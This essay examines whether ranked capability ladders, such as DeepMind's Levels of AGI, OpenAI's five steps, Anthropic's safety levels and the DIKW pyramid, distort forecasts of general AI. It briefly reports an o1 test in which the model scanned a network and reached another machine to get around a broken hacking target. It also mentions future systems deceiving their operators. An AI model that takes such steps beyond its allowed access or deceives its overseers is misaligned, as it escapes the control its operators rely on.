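# Do staged capability ladders mislead forecasts of general AI?

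## What a capability ladder is and how it enters a forecast

A capability ladder sorts AI systems, or kinds of knowledge, into ranked stages, called levels. AI companies and researchers use such ladders to describe progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ a good deal, so it matters whose definition a writer is using. Forecasters predict when AI will reach the levels, and some safety policies tie duties to them.

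Critics of capability ladders say that they cause bad forecasts, which is a stronger claim than saying they are imprecise. A vague scale does no harm if the forecaster never relies on the vague part, so we need to find where a belief about the ladder enters the prediction.

### What the ladders rank

The DIKW pyramid is a well-known ladder that came from information science rather than AI. It ranks kinds of knowledge, with data at the bottom, followed by information, knowledge and wisdom.

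The most familiar AI ladder has three levels: narrow AI, which does one task or a few; general AI; and superintelligence, which outperforms everyone at a wide range of tasks. The contrast between narrow and general AI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers felt that their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks such as chess, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* The first step up this ladder is a gain in breadth and the second is mostly a gain in performance, so the ladder does not track a single quantity.

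Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, a 2023 scheme described in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), ranks a system's performance mainly against that of skilled adults and separately records whether the system is narrow or general. OpenAI's five steps are closer to a ranking of uses. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them, from a company document that Bloomberg reproduced, as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) rank safeguards. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines each standard as a set of measures for training and deploying models safely, though until October 2024 the company also used "ASL" for tiers of models.

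The ladders rank different things, so the same number means something different on each. DeepMind's scheme places Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, at Level 4 for narrow AI. OpenAI's fourth level is AI that can aid in invention, which Deep Blue could not do. Anthropic's ASL-4 was a tier of protections, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the company never clearly defined it.

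### Order and distance

All these schemes give an order, but none has a unit for comparing the step from the first level to the second with the step from the fourth to the fifth.

The runners' places in a race (first, second, third) form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but not the distance between steps. You can't tell from the places alone whether the winner was ahead by a second or by ten minutes. The clock times at which the runners finish form an interval scale, on which equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured, so the two minutes from 10:02 to 10:04 are as long as the two minutes from 10:14 to 10:16.

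The terms "ordinal scale" and "interval scale" come from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by which changes to the numbers leave the scale intact. An ordinal scale allows any increasing function to be applied to its numbers, because the order survives. An interval scale allows only changes of the form *ax + b*, such as the conversion from Centigrade to Fahrenheit. Stevens's examples of ordinal scales include the hardness of minerals, the quality of leather and scales of intelligence. His examples of interval scales include calendar dates.

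A forecast that turns levels into dates can depend on how the levels are numbered. If a ladder's levels are numbered 1 to 5, and AI reached Level 1 in year 0 and Level 2 in year 3, a forecaster who draws a straight line gets one level every three years and expects Level 5 in year 12. The same levels could be numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The order is unchanged, so as an ordinal scale this is the same ladder, but the top level is now fifteen points above the first. At one point every three years, the straight line reaches the top in year 45, which is 33 years later only because the numerals changed.

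Stevens was fairly relaxed about treating ordinal scales as if they had equal steps. He held that, strictly, such numbers should not be averaged, but that averaging them often gives useful results and the error is only as large as the inequality of the steps. Statisticians have since disputed how far his classification should govern the choice of methods. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use it to guide the design of statistical software ignore both old criticisms and later advances in data analysis. Their objection does not change the fact that a ranking contains no distances, so a forecaster who needs distances has to get them from somewhere else.

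### What a forecast needs

A usable forecast has an event, a date, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The forecaster either fixes the date and estimates the probability, or fixes the probability (usually at 50 percent) and estimates the date.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a typical forecast from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median estimate gave a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. The probability and date are clear enough, but the review describes the event in two different ways. In one place it is machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another it is systems that can do most human professions at least as well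 as a typical person. A machine could easily meet the second description but not the first, so without resolution criteria two honest judges could disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

Prediction platforms have to settle the questions they post, and they cannot settle "reaching AGI" as it stands, so they replace it with concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues think this narrows the target and probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. They also separate three events that people often treat as one: when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

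### Three ways in

The simplest way to use a ladder in a forecast is to take one of its levels as the event to predict. For example, a forecaster might ask when "Competent AGI" will arrive, a level DeepMind's ladder defines as performance at or above the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think this level best matches many earlier definitions of AGI. They place OpenAI's charter definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, two levels higher. OpenAI's own ladder is harder to use this way. When news of it came out, Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where on the scale AGI was.

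A forecaster can also use a ladder to predict the path of progress. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that plans its approach before it answers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that o1 was taking OpenAI from the first of its five levels to the beginning of the second. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), he added that this move had taken a while but that the second level "enables level three relatively quickly". This implies a forecast that agents, the third level, will come after reasoners, the second, that reasoning will make them possible, and that the next gap will be shorter than the last. The ladder supplies only the order. Altman's beliefs about causes and timing must have come from elsewhere, presumably from knowledge of the company's research, but a listener who hears them in the language of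 levels may not notice that they aren't part of the ladder.

Anthropic's 2024 policy also relies on capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. For example, a model requires the ASL-3 protections if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Safeguards take time to build, so Anthropic has to forecast when a model will reach a threshold. For its threshold on automated AI research, it chose an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, and aimed to have the stronger security at least nearly in place by the time a model reached it. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, keeps the ASL-3 protections, but Williams and Freund report that it specifies measures only for the next capability level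 and no longer for a series of higher tiers.

A policy can have triggers without having a ladder. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their longer timelines if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. Neither trigger is a level in a ranking, so we can ask what a ranking adds to any given policy.

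### Five assumptions

A forecaster who uses a ladder in one of these ways may also adopt assumptions, often without stating them, and five of these matter most. The ladder's designers may not share them, and in several cases have said they do not.

1. *Abilities arrive in the ladder's order.* On a ladder of percentiles part of this is true by definition, since no system can reach the 90th percentile on a set of tasks while it remains below the 50th on the same set. Between different kinds of ability, such as solving problems and taking actions, the order is a claim about the world. Someone who sees no good reasoners yet, and therefore expects no useful agents soon, relies on it.

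2. *The steps are comparable in size.* This is what licenses the straight line in the example above. Morris and colleagues do not make the assumption. They write that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that it may speed up once systems can learn new skills.

3. *One label can describe an uneven system.* In September 2023 the same authors rated the leading language models "Emerging AGI", although the models already wrote short essays and simple code at the "Competent" level. A system that is far above human level in some tasks and below it in others has a jagged profile. *Levels of AGI* allows for this, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the scheme as one that treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. A forecaster who dates only the overall label assumes that the label still carries the information that matters.

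4. *The last level is a fixed target.* Two forecasts made five years apart are comparable only if they concern the same event. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that no established procedure governs how DeepMind's levels, or the benchmarks for them, would change. Policies depend on this as well: the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that varying definitions of AGI could change how governments' policies apply.

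5. *Someone can observe the crossing of a level.* Without this a forecast never resolves and a trigger never fires. DeepMind's researchers proposed no benchmark for their levels and left open what share of tasks a system must pass. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research.

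A ladder misleads people only if they rely on a false assumption. Two forecasters might both give a 50 percent chance of Competent AGI by 2032, but use different methods. One counts the years between earlier levels and projects them forward. The other lists tests, studies the trend on each, and uses DeepMind's label only to name the question. If the steps between levels prove very unequal, the first forecast loses its basis, while the second is unaffected.

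Showing that a forecaster relied on a false assumption does not quite prove that the ladder made the forecast worse. The forecaster might have done no better without the ladder, or might have been wrong for another reason. To show harm, one must compare the forecast either with what happened or with a forecast made by other means from the same evidence. For general AI, the first comparison is mostly unavailable because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its methods.

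## The case for levels: DeepMind's Levels of AGI and OpenAI's five steps

The people who design capability ladders seldom offer them as a forecasting method. They object to treating general AI as a single threshold and then arguing over whether a given system has crossed it. Before proposing any levels, Morris and colleagues reviewed nine well-known definitions of AGI and asked what each got right and wrong.

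The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, often shows only how easily a machine can fool people, and language models already pass some versions of it. Definitions that require consciousness are hard to apply because there is no agreed test for it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. A system that fails some of these may not be general, but it is unclear whether passing all five would be enough. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues find this test narrow and possibly dangerous, since the machine's only goal would be profit. The least demanding standard comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best language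 models were already AGI because they could discuss so many subjects and attempt so many tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth is not enough if the system's code and mathematics are unreliable.

### Six principles

"Levels of AGI" bases six principles for a usable definition of AGI on this review. Four of these concern what the definition should measure and how. It should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine needs neither consciousness nor brain-like machinery to qualify. It should measure generality and performance together. It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, without requiring a body. Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score automatically.

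A definition of AGI should also be based on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because law, cost and public opinion can all delay the use of a capable system. Under this rule, a forecast of "Competent AGI" predicts when a system will have the required abilities, not when anyone will deploy it.

The remaining principle is to define the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint, and most of the argument for a ladder depends on it. "Levels of AGI" models its ladder on the standard levels of driving automation because, it argues, those levels made policy and progress on self-driving cars easier to discuss. It also argues that a ladder lets rival definitions coexist. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition fits the Emerging level, Suleyman's fits Competent, and the one in OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional, originally called "Virtuoso".

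Suppose one forecaster says AGI arrived in 2023 and another expects it in 2032. If the first means Emerging AGI and the second means Exceptional AGI, they may not disagree about AI at all, and they can use the ladder to find this out quickly, even though nobody knows the distance between its levels. This is probably the best argument for using ladders in forecasting, and a critic who wants to abolish them has to explain what would serve the same purpose.

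### Performance and generality

The scheme is a grid with two values for generality, narrow and general, and six for performance. The examples below are some of those Morris and colleagues give.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
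| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill being tested. For example, a test of written English compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the middle levels harder to reach than they sound. Most adults cannot read a chest X-ray, so a program that beat 90 percent of all adults at it might still be worse than every radiologist.

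"Levels of AGI" does not always keep to its own comparison group. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But the paper's rule calls for a comparison with people who know how to draw, not with the general public, and the rating might well be lower against working illustrators. If the paper that defines the scale makes this mistake, forecasters who borrow the word "Expert" presumably will too.

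The percentiles give some indication of distance in human ability, but not of how long AI needs to cover it. If skill follows a bell curve, the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles lie at 0, 1.28 and 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the steps from Competent to Expert and from Expert to Exceptional are fairly similar in size. The size of the last step, to "better than all humans", depends on how many people practise the skill. One person in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average and one in a million about 4.8, so the bar is higher for chess, which millions of people play, than for a craft with a few hundred practitioners.

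Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They think the answer may depend on the task. For example, it would be more informative to compare a self-driving car's safety with that of a driver who has modern safety aids than with that of a driver who has none. This complicates forecasting because, if people may use AI, every improvement in AI also raises the human performance that the next system has to match.

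A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so the chatbots of September 2023 were rated only "Emerging AGI" even though they wrote essays and code at the Competent level. Mathematics and factual accuracy were among the tasks that held them back. "Levels of AGI" recommends that developers also publish the mixture of levels in a model's documentation, so that users and policymakers can see how uneven its abilities are. The objection that one label hides this unevenness is therefore an objection to using the label alone, which the paper advises against.

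A system can have two levels even on a single task. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2 as Expert for what it can produce but Competent for what it does in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that get its best results. There was even a market for prompts written by skilled users. The paper's principle about potential favors the higher rating, but it also calls for tests that approximate performance in real use, which favors the lower one. It does not settle which rating a forecaster should predict.

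### Risks at each level

Morris and colleagues argue that levels also help with safety, because policymakers who think only about the endpoint may neglect the risks that come earlier. At the Emerging and Competent levels, the risks come mostly from people misusing a system or trusting it with a task that it gets wrong. At the Expert level, machines can replace workers in more industries, so job losses and economic disruption become likely, though the risk of simple mistakes probably falls. Extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, belong mainly to the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. "Levels of AGI" adds that international relations could become unstable if AI moves between levels faster than regulation and diplomacy can follow.

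Some risks shrink as the level rises while others grow, which is a good reason to have several stages. A separate scale covers autonomy, because a very capable system does not necessarily act on its own.

*Levels of AGI* includes a caveat that somewhat weakens this part of the case. It warns that a system could acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, and that this combination might be dangerous. Such a system could be Emerging overall, and anyone who relied on that label to infer that it posed only the risks of an Emerging system would be wrong because of the ladder. The paper proposes a partial remedy: any future benchmark for AGI should include the abilities monitored under Anthropic's safety policy.

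People in the industry still propose tying safeguards to stages. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on how intelligent superintelligence may become, and to have safeguards ready before each further step. DeepMind's grid could not supply those steps, because its top level covers every system that outperforms all humans.

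### How many tasks are "most tasks"?

Morris and colleagues provide no benchmark with the grid, saying that building one is too complex, and needs too many points of view, for a single paper. They want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. They also note that a tester can show that a system is not an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that it is one requires testing it on a broad suite of tasks and then assuming that any undiscovered failures are too unusual to matter.

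"Levels of AGI" does not fix the share of tasks that a system has to pass. It requires a given performance on "most" tasks in one place and refers to passing "the majority" of a benchmark in another. Elsewhere it predicts that the share will be "a very high percentage", though probably not all, since individual people also perform unevenly across tasks. It gives 90 percent as an example of a rule but does not adopt it. These phrases are compatible, but they allow anything from 51 percent to the high nineties.

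Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, and a system scores between the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults on 12 of them, at the 60th percentile on 5, and at the 20th on 3. Its rating then depends on the rule for combining those scores into a single level.

| Share of tasks required | Number of tasks | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than half | 11 | Expert | 12 tasks reach the 90th percentile |
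| 80 percent | 16 | Competent | 17 tasks reach the 50th percentile, but only 12 reach the 90th |
| 90 percent | 18 | Emerging | 17 tasks reach the 50th percentile, one too few |

The choice of tasks matters as much as the share of them a system must do well. If the testers split each of the three weak tasks into two, the benchmark has 23 tasks, and the 17 good results make up 74 percent of them. Under the 80 percent rule, the system drops from Competent to Emerging even though it has not changed.

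Three forecasters could agree on all the facts above, and that about two more tasks will reach the 90th percentile each year, but still disagree about when "Expert AGI" will arrive. The forecaster who reads "most" as more than half says it is already here. The one who reads it as 80 percent needs four more tasks and says two years. The one who reads it as 90 percent needs six more. Only five tasks are in the middle group, so the sixth must be a weak one that climbs from the 20th percentile to the 90th. This forecaster says three years if that happens on schedule, and has no date to give if the weak tasks stay weak.

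The question these forecasters answered was incomplete, and they can fix it by writing the list of tasks and the required share into the resolution criteria. They made no error about AI, and the ladder did not make any of their predictions worse. The three answers become misleading if someone who doesn't know the rules behind them averages them or reports them as a disagreement among experts about the speed of progress.

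Relying on the label alone can also make a reader's forecast worse. Under the 90 percent rule, the system could improve to the 90th percentile on all five middling tasks and still be rated Emerging because of the three weak ones. Someone who saw the same rating several years running might conclude that progress had stalled and push back their dates, even though the system had reached expert performance on 17 of the 20 tasks.

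### OpenAI's five steps

OpenAI introduced its ladder, which runs from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to organizations, at a staff meeting in July 2024. A company document describes each level in one line. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving* gives fuller descriptions, some of which set different requirements. In the document, reasoners do "human-level problem-solving", while in Bloomberg's account they solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools. The document describes agents only as systems that can take actions, whereas Bloomberg describes systems that can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. A program that books a restaurant table meets the first description of an agent but falls far short of the second, so a forecast for "Level 3" could differ by years depending on which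 description the forecaster had read.

Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI drew up the levels. They planned to gather comments from employees, investors and the board, and said they might adjust the levels over time. At a staff meeting, they said the company was at Level 1 and about to reach Level 2, and they demonstrated a research project with GPT-4 that they thought showed some human-like reasoning.

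The case for OpenAI's ladder is that its levels, unlike DeepMind's, describe things an outsider might notice without a benchmark or a sample of skilled adults. A customer can tell whether a program will work unsupervised for three days, even without knowing whether it reaches the 90th percentile on any task. Axios welcomed the company's effort to define a vague goal but suspected that it had only replaced one vague term with others, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI itself.

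### Levels or applications?

A more basic objection is that the five steps are different uses of AI rather than levels, and nothing guarantees that they will arrive in the listed order. A courier works all day without supervision but may be unable to solve doctoral-level problems. Many successful companies have never invented anything. If people and firms can have the later abilities without the earlier ones, perhaps machines can too. An AI might run a business without innovating, or make discoveries but be unable to work unsupervised for an afternoon. Calling these steps levels implies that OpenAI knew what each one required and that they would come in sequence, but by July 2024 it had published no argument for either.

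The top of the ladder is also odd. An AI that does the work of a whole organization can do more than any one person, so the scale appears to run past human-level AI into superintelligence without marking the boundary between them.

The best reply is to claim the order only for general-purpose language models, not for intelligence in general. The courier is then no counterexample, because couriers did not learn to act by first learning to predict text. Language models can already read instructions and write commands, but they cannot work alone for long because their mistakes accumulate. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish about 8 percent of these jobs. If better reasoning raises its accuracy to 99.5 percent, it will finish about 78 percent. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes,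 so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest gain in reasoning could similarly turn a poor agent into a useful one. This would explain why Altman expected the second level to lead quickly to the third.

The steps can also be ranked by how much work a person can hand over before checking the result: an answer, then a hard problem, then several days of tasks, then a line of research, then the running of an organization. OpenAI did not put it this way, as far as the reporting shows, but on this reading the steps do form an ordinal scale. This reading fits innovators less well, because a new idea can come out of a single exchange with a chatbot and need not involve handing over more work than an agent gets.

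### What OpenAI has released since 2024

OpenAI's releases have followed the sequence fairly closely so far. ChatGPT was the chatbot, and Altman described o1, released in September 2024, as the beginning of the reasoners. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that agents that could do real cognitive work, above all writing code, had arrived that year. He expected systems that could find novel insights to arrive in 2026, and thought that robots able to do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. He did not number these stages, but the first two match the third and fourth steps of OpenAI's ladder, which does not include robots.

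The prediction about 2026 came true. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, proposed by one of its models, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. In October it published another post on AI progress in mathematics, one of the two weaknesses that DeepMind's researchers had identified in the chatbots of 2023.

The fifth step is still some way off, even at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Asirvatham and Mokski's *The future of the firm*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives only their own views, also describes a company that still has people in it. It discusses how AI might enter a firm's org chart "beneath, beside, and between us".

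This record gives the ladder some support, but less than it first seems to. OpenAI chose the order of its own releases, and it already had a reasoning project to show on the day it presented the levels, so the second step was hardly a prediction. The steps also overlap. OpenAI tested o1, supposedly only just a reasoner, on a hacking exercise whose target turned out not to be running. Axios reported that the model scanned the network, found another machine, and got what it needed from there, which is a fair small-scale example of taking actions. Axios also described the agents that Salesforce and other companies were then building as a separate path from OpenAI's work on reasoning.

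The wording of the fourth step is also a problem. The company document defines innovators as AI that can aid in invention. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was helping scientists before ChatGPT existed, so on a literal reading a narrow system had reached the fourth step before OpenAI reached the first. The ladder seems to be meant only for general-purpose models, but then a forecaster who uses it to predict when AI will start to contribute to science will miss early cases from narrow systems.

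OpenAI has since made forecasts with other stages. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would have systems able to do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. The company announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. It defined a "research intern" as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is close to Bloomberg's description of agents, except that Bloomberg's counts the days the system spends working rather than the days a person would need. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki at the same time called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

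These two forecasts put dates on stages, and both did well over about a year, which counts against the claim that thinking in stages must spoil a prediction. They are weak evidence that stages help, because both forecasters knew what the company was building and the company measured its own success. An outsider could have learned less from the ladder alone. OpenAI announced its research intern on September 6 and the Navier–Stokes result on September 8, so anyone who was waiting for agents that could handle several days of work before expecting new mathematics had two days' notice.

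### Scoring the definitions

In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compared several definitions of AGI, testing whether each could settle a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived. It scored each definition as high, partial or low on the same five criteria.

Levels of AGI scores high for generality, because breadth is an explicit part of the grid and nobody can drop it after seeing a system's results. It also scores high for stating clearly what role autonomy plays. It gets partial scores on the other three criteria. It describes what a benchmark should be like but does not supply one, so judges cannot yet run the test. It has public versions but no fixed procedure for revising the levels, which lowers its score for stability over time. It also does not fully specify the people it compares the machine with.

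The reason given for that last score is a little strange. The paper says the relation between percentiles and levels remains open, but the grid gives it exactly. The score itself still seems fair, because nobody has said who counts as a skilled adult for each task, and the rating of DALL-E 2 shows how much a system's level can depend on that.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter partly meets all five criteria. The looser definition, a system that beats people at most cognitive tasks, scores low on four. Two others score higher than DeepMind's on having a usable test and a clear standard of comparison, but are less explicit about autonomy. One requires a system to match a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability. The other, from the AI researcher François Chollet, measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles.

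The paper does not score OpenAI's five steps, but they would probably do worse than DeepMind's levels by its rules. At least in Bloomberg's version, only the "reasoners" step includes a comparison with humans. OpenAI also reserved the right to change the levels without saying how it would record the changes.

One author chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave all the scores, and acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether other raters would agree. The author also notes that someone trying to predict when AGI will arrive would weight the criteria differently and favor definitions tied to measurable trends. Such a forecaster would give less weight to the high scores of Levels of AGI and more to its lack of a runnable test, since without one there are no past results from which to draw a trend.

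Chollet's definition does have a test, a series of puzzle sets called ARC-AGI, but it is not ideal for forecasting either. When the first set became too easy to beat with large amounts of computing power, its makers publicly replaced it with a harder one and explained why. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 percent on the harder set. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, so a forecaster cannot simply treat them as a single trend.

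## The case against hierarchies: the data-information-knowledge-wisdom pyramid

Information scientists were arguing about a ladder called the DIKW pyramid long before anyone numbered the stages of AI. The pyramid became part of standard teaching in information science and management, and critics have been identifying its flaws for more than twenty years. Some, but not all, of their complaints also apply to AI ladders.

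The best-known version comes from Russell Ackoff, a management consultant and former professor at the Wharton School. Bernstein, in *The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis*, reports that Ackoff presented it in 1988, in his presidential address to the International Society for General Systems Research, and published it the following year. T. S. Eliot had already lamented the wisdom lost in knowledge, and the knowledge lost in information, in 1934. In *The Problem with the Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy* (2010), the technology writer David Weinberger credits Milan Zeleny with a similar hierarchy a couple of years before Ackoff's.

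### Ackoff's layers

Ackoff defines data as symbols that represent the properties of objects and events, obtained by observation. *The Knowledge Pyramid* (Frické, 2019) gives the example of an unmanned weather station that records daily high and low temperatures. Information is data that someone has selected or processed to answer a question, usually one that begins with "who", "what", "where", "when" or "how many". For example, someone could use the station's readings to calculate the average temperature for July, which the station doesn't record.

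Knowledge is know-how, which turns information into instructions for controlling a system. An engineer who knows how a building's cooling works can turn the July average into a setting for the machine. Ackoff's next layer, which most later versions leave out, is understanding, the ability to assess and correct errors. The engineer needs it when the offices are still too hot. Wisdom is the ability to see the long-term consequences of an act and judge them against an ideal Ackoff called omnicompetence, the ability to satisfy every desire. A wise engineer might ask whether anyone should have built a glass tower in that climate. Bernstein points out that this is a manager's view of knowledge, in which each step up brings more control, while inquiry and discovery play little part.

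Each layer of the pyramid refines the one below, so it should be smaller. Ackoff wrote that the average human mind consists of 40 percent data, 30 percent information, 20 percent knowledge, 10 percent understanding and virtually no wisdom. Frické remarks that Ackoff seems to have made these numbers up. They are also hard to reconcile with Ackoff's statement that each category includes the ones below it. If knowledge included information, and information included data, the shares would overlap, but Ackoff's add up to 100 percent as though the layers were separate.

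In 1994 he gave different numbers. *An Ounce of Wisdom or Two Tons of Data?* quotes a talk to educators in which he valued an ounce of each layer, from information up to wisdom, at a pound of the layer below it. A pound is 16 ounces, so each of the four steps multiplies the value by 16, and an ounce of wisdom is worth 65,536 ounces of data, or about two tons.

Ackoff's shares of the mind fall by equal differences from one layer to the next, while his values rise by equal ratios. The two sets don't contradict each other, because they describe different things and the second was only an aphorism. But Ackoff had measured neither, so a forecaster who used either set as the distance between layers would be relying on Ackoff's preference for regular numbers.

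### A forecast about wisdom

Ackoff's address also contained a forecast about machines. He thought that progress in efficiency and understanding rests on a logic that people can in principle specify and therefore program. But he predicted that man "will never be able to assign to automata" the systems that generate wisdom. His reason was that the value of an act depends on who performs it, and that ethics lies in how people reach a decision, not in the decision itself. He wrote more cautiously that wisdom "may well be" part of what separates people from machines.

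Nobody can ever confirm Ackoff's forecast that machines will never have wisdom, and his account of wisdom leaves very little that could prove it wrong. A machine might give exactly the same advice as the wisest person alive and still not count as wise, because his account depends on what kind of adviser gives the advice. Ackoff also thought that people have virtually no wisdom, which leaves hardly anyone to compare the machine with.

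Some other definitions make the forecast easier to test. *Data, Information, Knowledge, Wisdom (DIKW)* (Baškarada and Koronios, 2013) lists several from textbooks, drawing on an earlier review by Jennifer Rowley. One textbook defines wisdom as accumulated knowledge that allows a person to apply concepts from one domain to new problems. Language models now do this every day, so by that definition Ackoff was wrong. Another book requires ethical judgment related to an individual's belief system, which makes the forecast hard to test again because people disagree about whether a machine has beliefs.

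Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2023), in *From Knowledge to Wisdom*, argue that large language models already have wisdom to some degree, though they call it "illusory". They define wisdom as applying knowledge correctly, through effective behavior, to create practical and ethical value. They count an artificial agent as wise in its own domain if it meets a specification that covers every situation it may face there and the ethical rules it must follow. A driverless car that handled every road it was built for, within suitable ethical limits, would be wise by this standard even if it could not give personal advice. They accept that whether Ackoff's claim is true depends on what people expect of a wise system.

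Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also use the pyramid to predict that computing, having climbed from data to information to knowledge, will naturally extend to systems that generate wisdom. Ackoff used the same layers to predict that computers would never generate it. Since the order of the layers is the same in both forecasts, the disagreement must come from how each defines wisdom.

The pyramid may not have made Ackoff's forecast worse. He based his "never" on a view about ethics that someone could hold without knowing about the pyramid. But by making wisdom the top layer, he made a claim about who can be a moral agent look like a claim about how capable machines would become. Someone who heard it that way in 1988 might have concluded that machines would never give useful ethical advice or make good long-term plans, but neither conclusion follows.

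The other half of his forecast was more accurate, since machines now answer questions and write instructions. But his reasoning was partly wrong, because language models learned to do this mostly from examples of text rather than from logic that programmers specified.

### Can people make one layer from another?

The pyramid's main claim is that each layer comes from the one below. In his 2009 paper *The knowledge pyramid*, Frické argues that the hierarchy contains a central logical error and is unsound. His later article with the same title goes through the steps.

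The statement "all rattlesnakes are dangerous" presumably counts as information, but it does not follow from any number of data entries, which record particular cases such as "rattlesnake A is dangerous". Even if a database lists a thousand rattlesnakes, all of them dangerous, there could be a harmless one that nobody has recorded. The general statement would then be false even though every entry was true. Frické explains that ordinary databases cannot even express "all", because they hold only statements that certain things exist and have certain properties, joined by "and".

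Some information also concerns things that nobody observes. For Ackoff, data are records of observable properties, but physicists know the mass of an electron very precisely without observing it directly.

These arguments work if "comes from" means "follows logically from". A defender of the pyramid could mean only that the data are good evidence for the conclusion. A thousand dangerous rattlesnakes and no harmless ones are good evidence that the next one will be dangerous, and statisticians routinely reason this way. Frické is dismissive of this kind of inference, but his objection has force even if one accepts it. The word "all" in "all rattlesnakes are dangerous" was not in the data, so filtering could not have extracted it and someone had to add it. Forecasters also add something that isn't in the data whenever they extend a trend beyond the last point on a graph, whether or not they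 use a ladder.

Ilkka Tuomi argued in *Data Is More Than Knowledge* (1999) that the pyramid is in the wrong order, and that people need knowledge before they can have information, and information before they can have data. In the usual view, as Tuomi describes it, data are simple facts that become information when someone combines them into a meaningful structure, and information becomes knowledge when someone puts it in context and can use it to make predictions.

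A voltmeter shows why this is plausible. The engineer's datum is that the voltage is 2 volts, not that the needle points to 2, and inferring the voltage from the needle requires a theory of circuits and instruments. Expertise also affects the step from data to information. Baškarada and Koronios note that a doctor can get more information than a patient from the same blood test.

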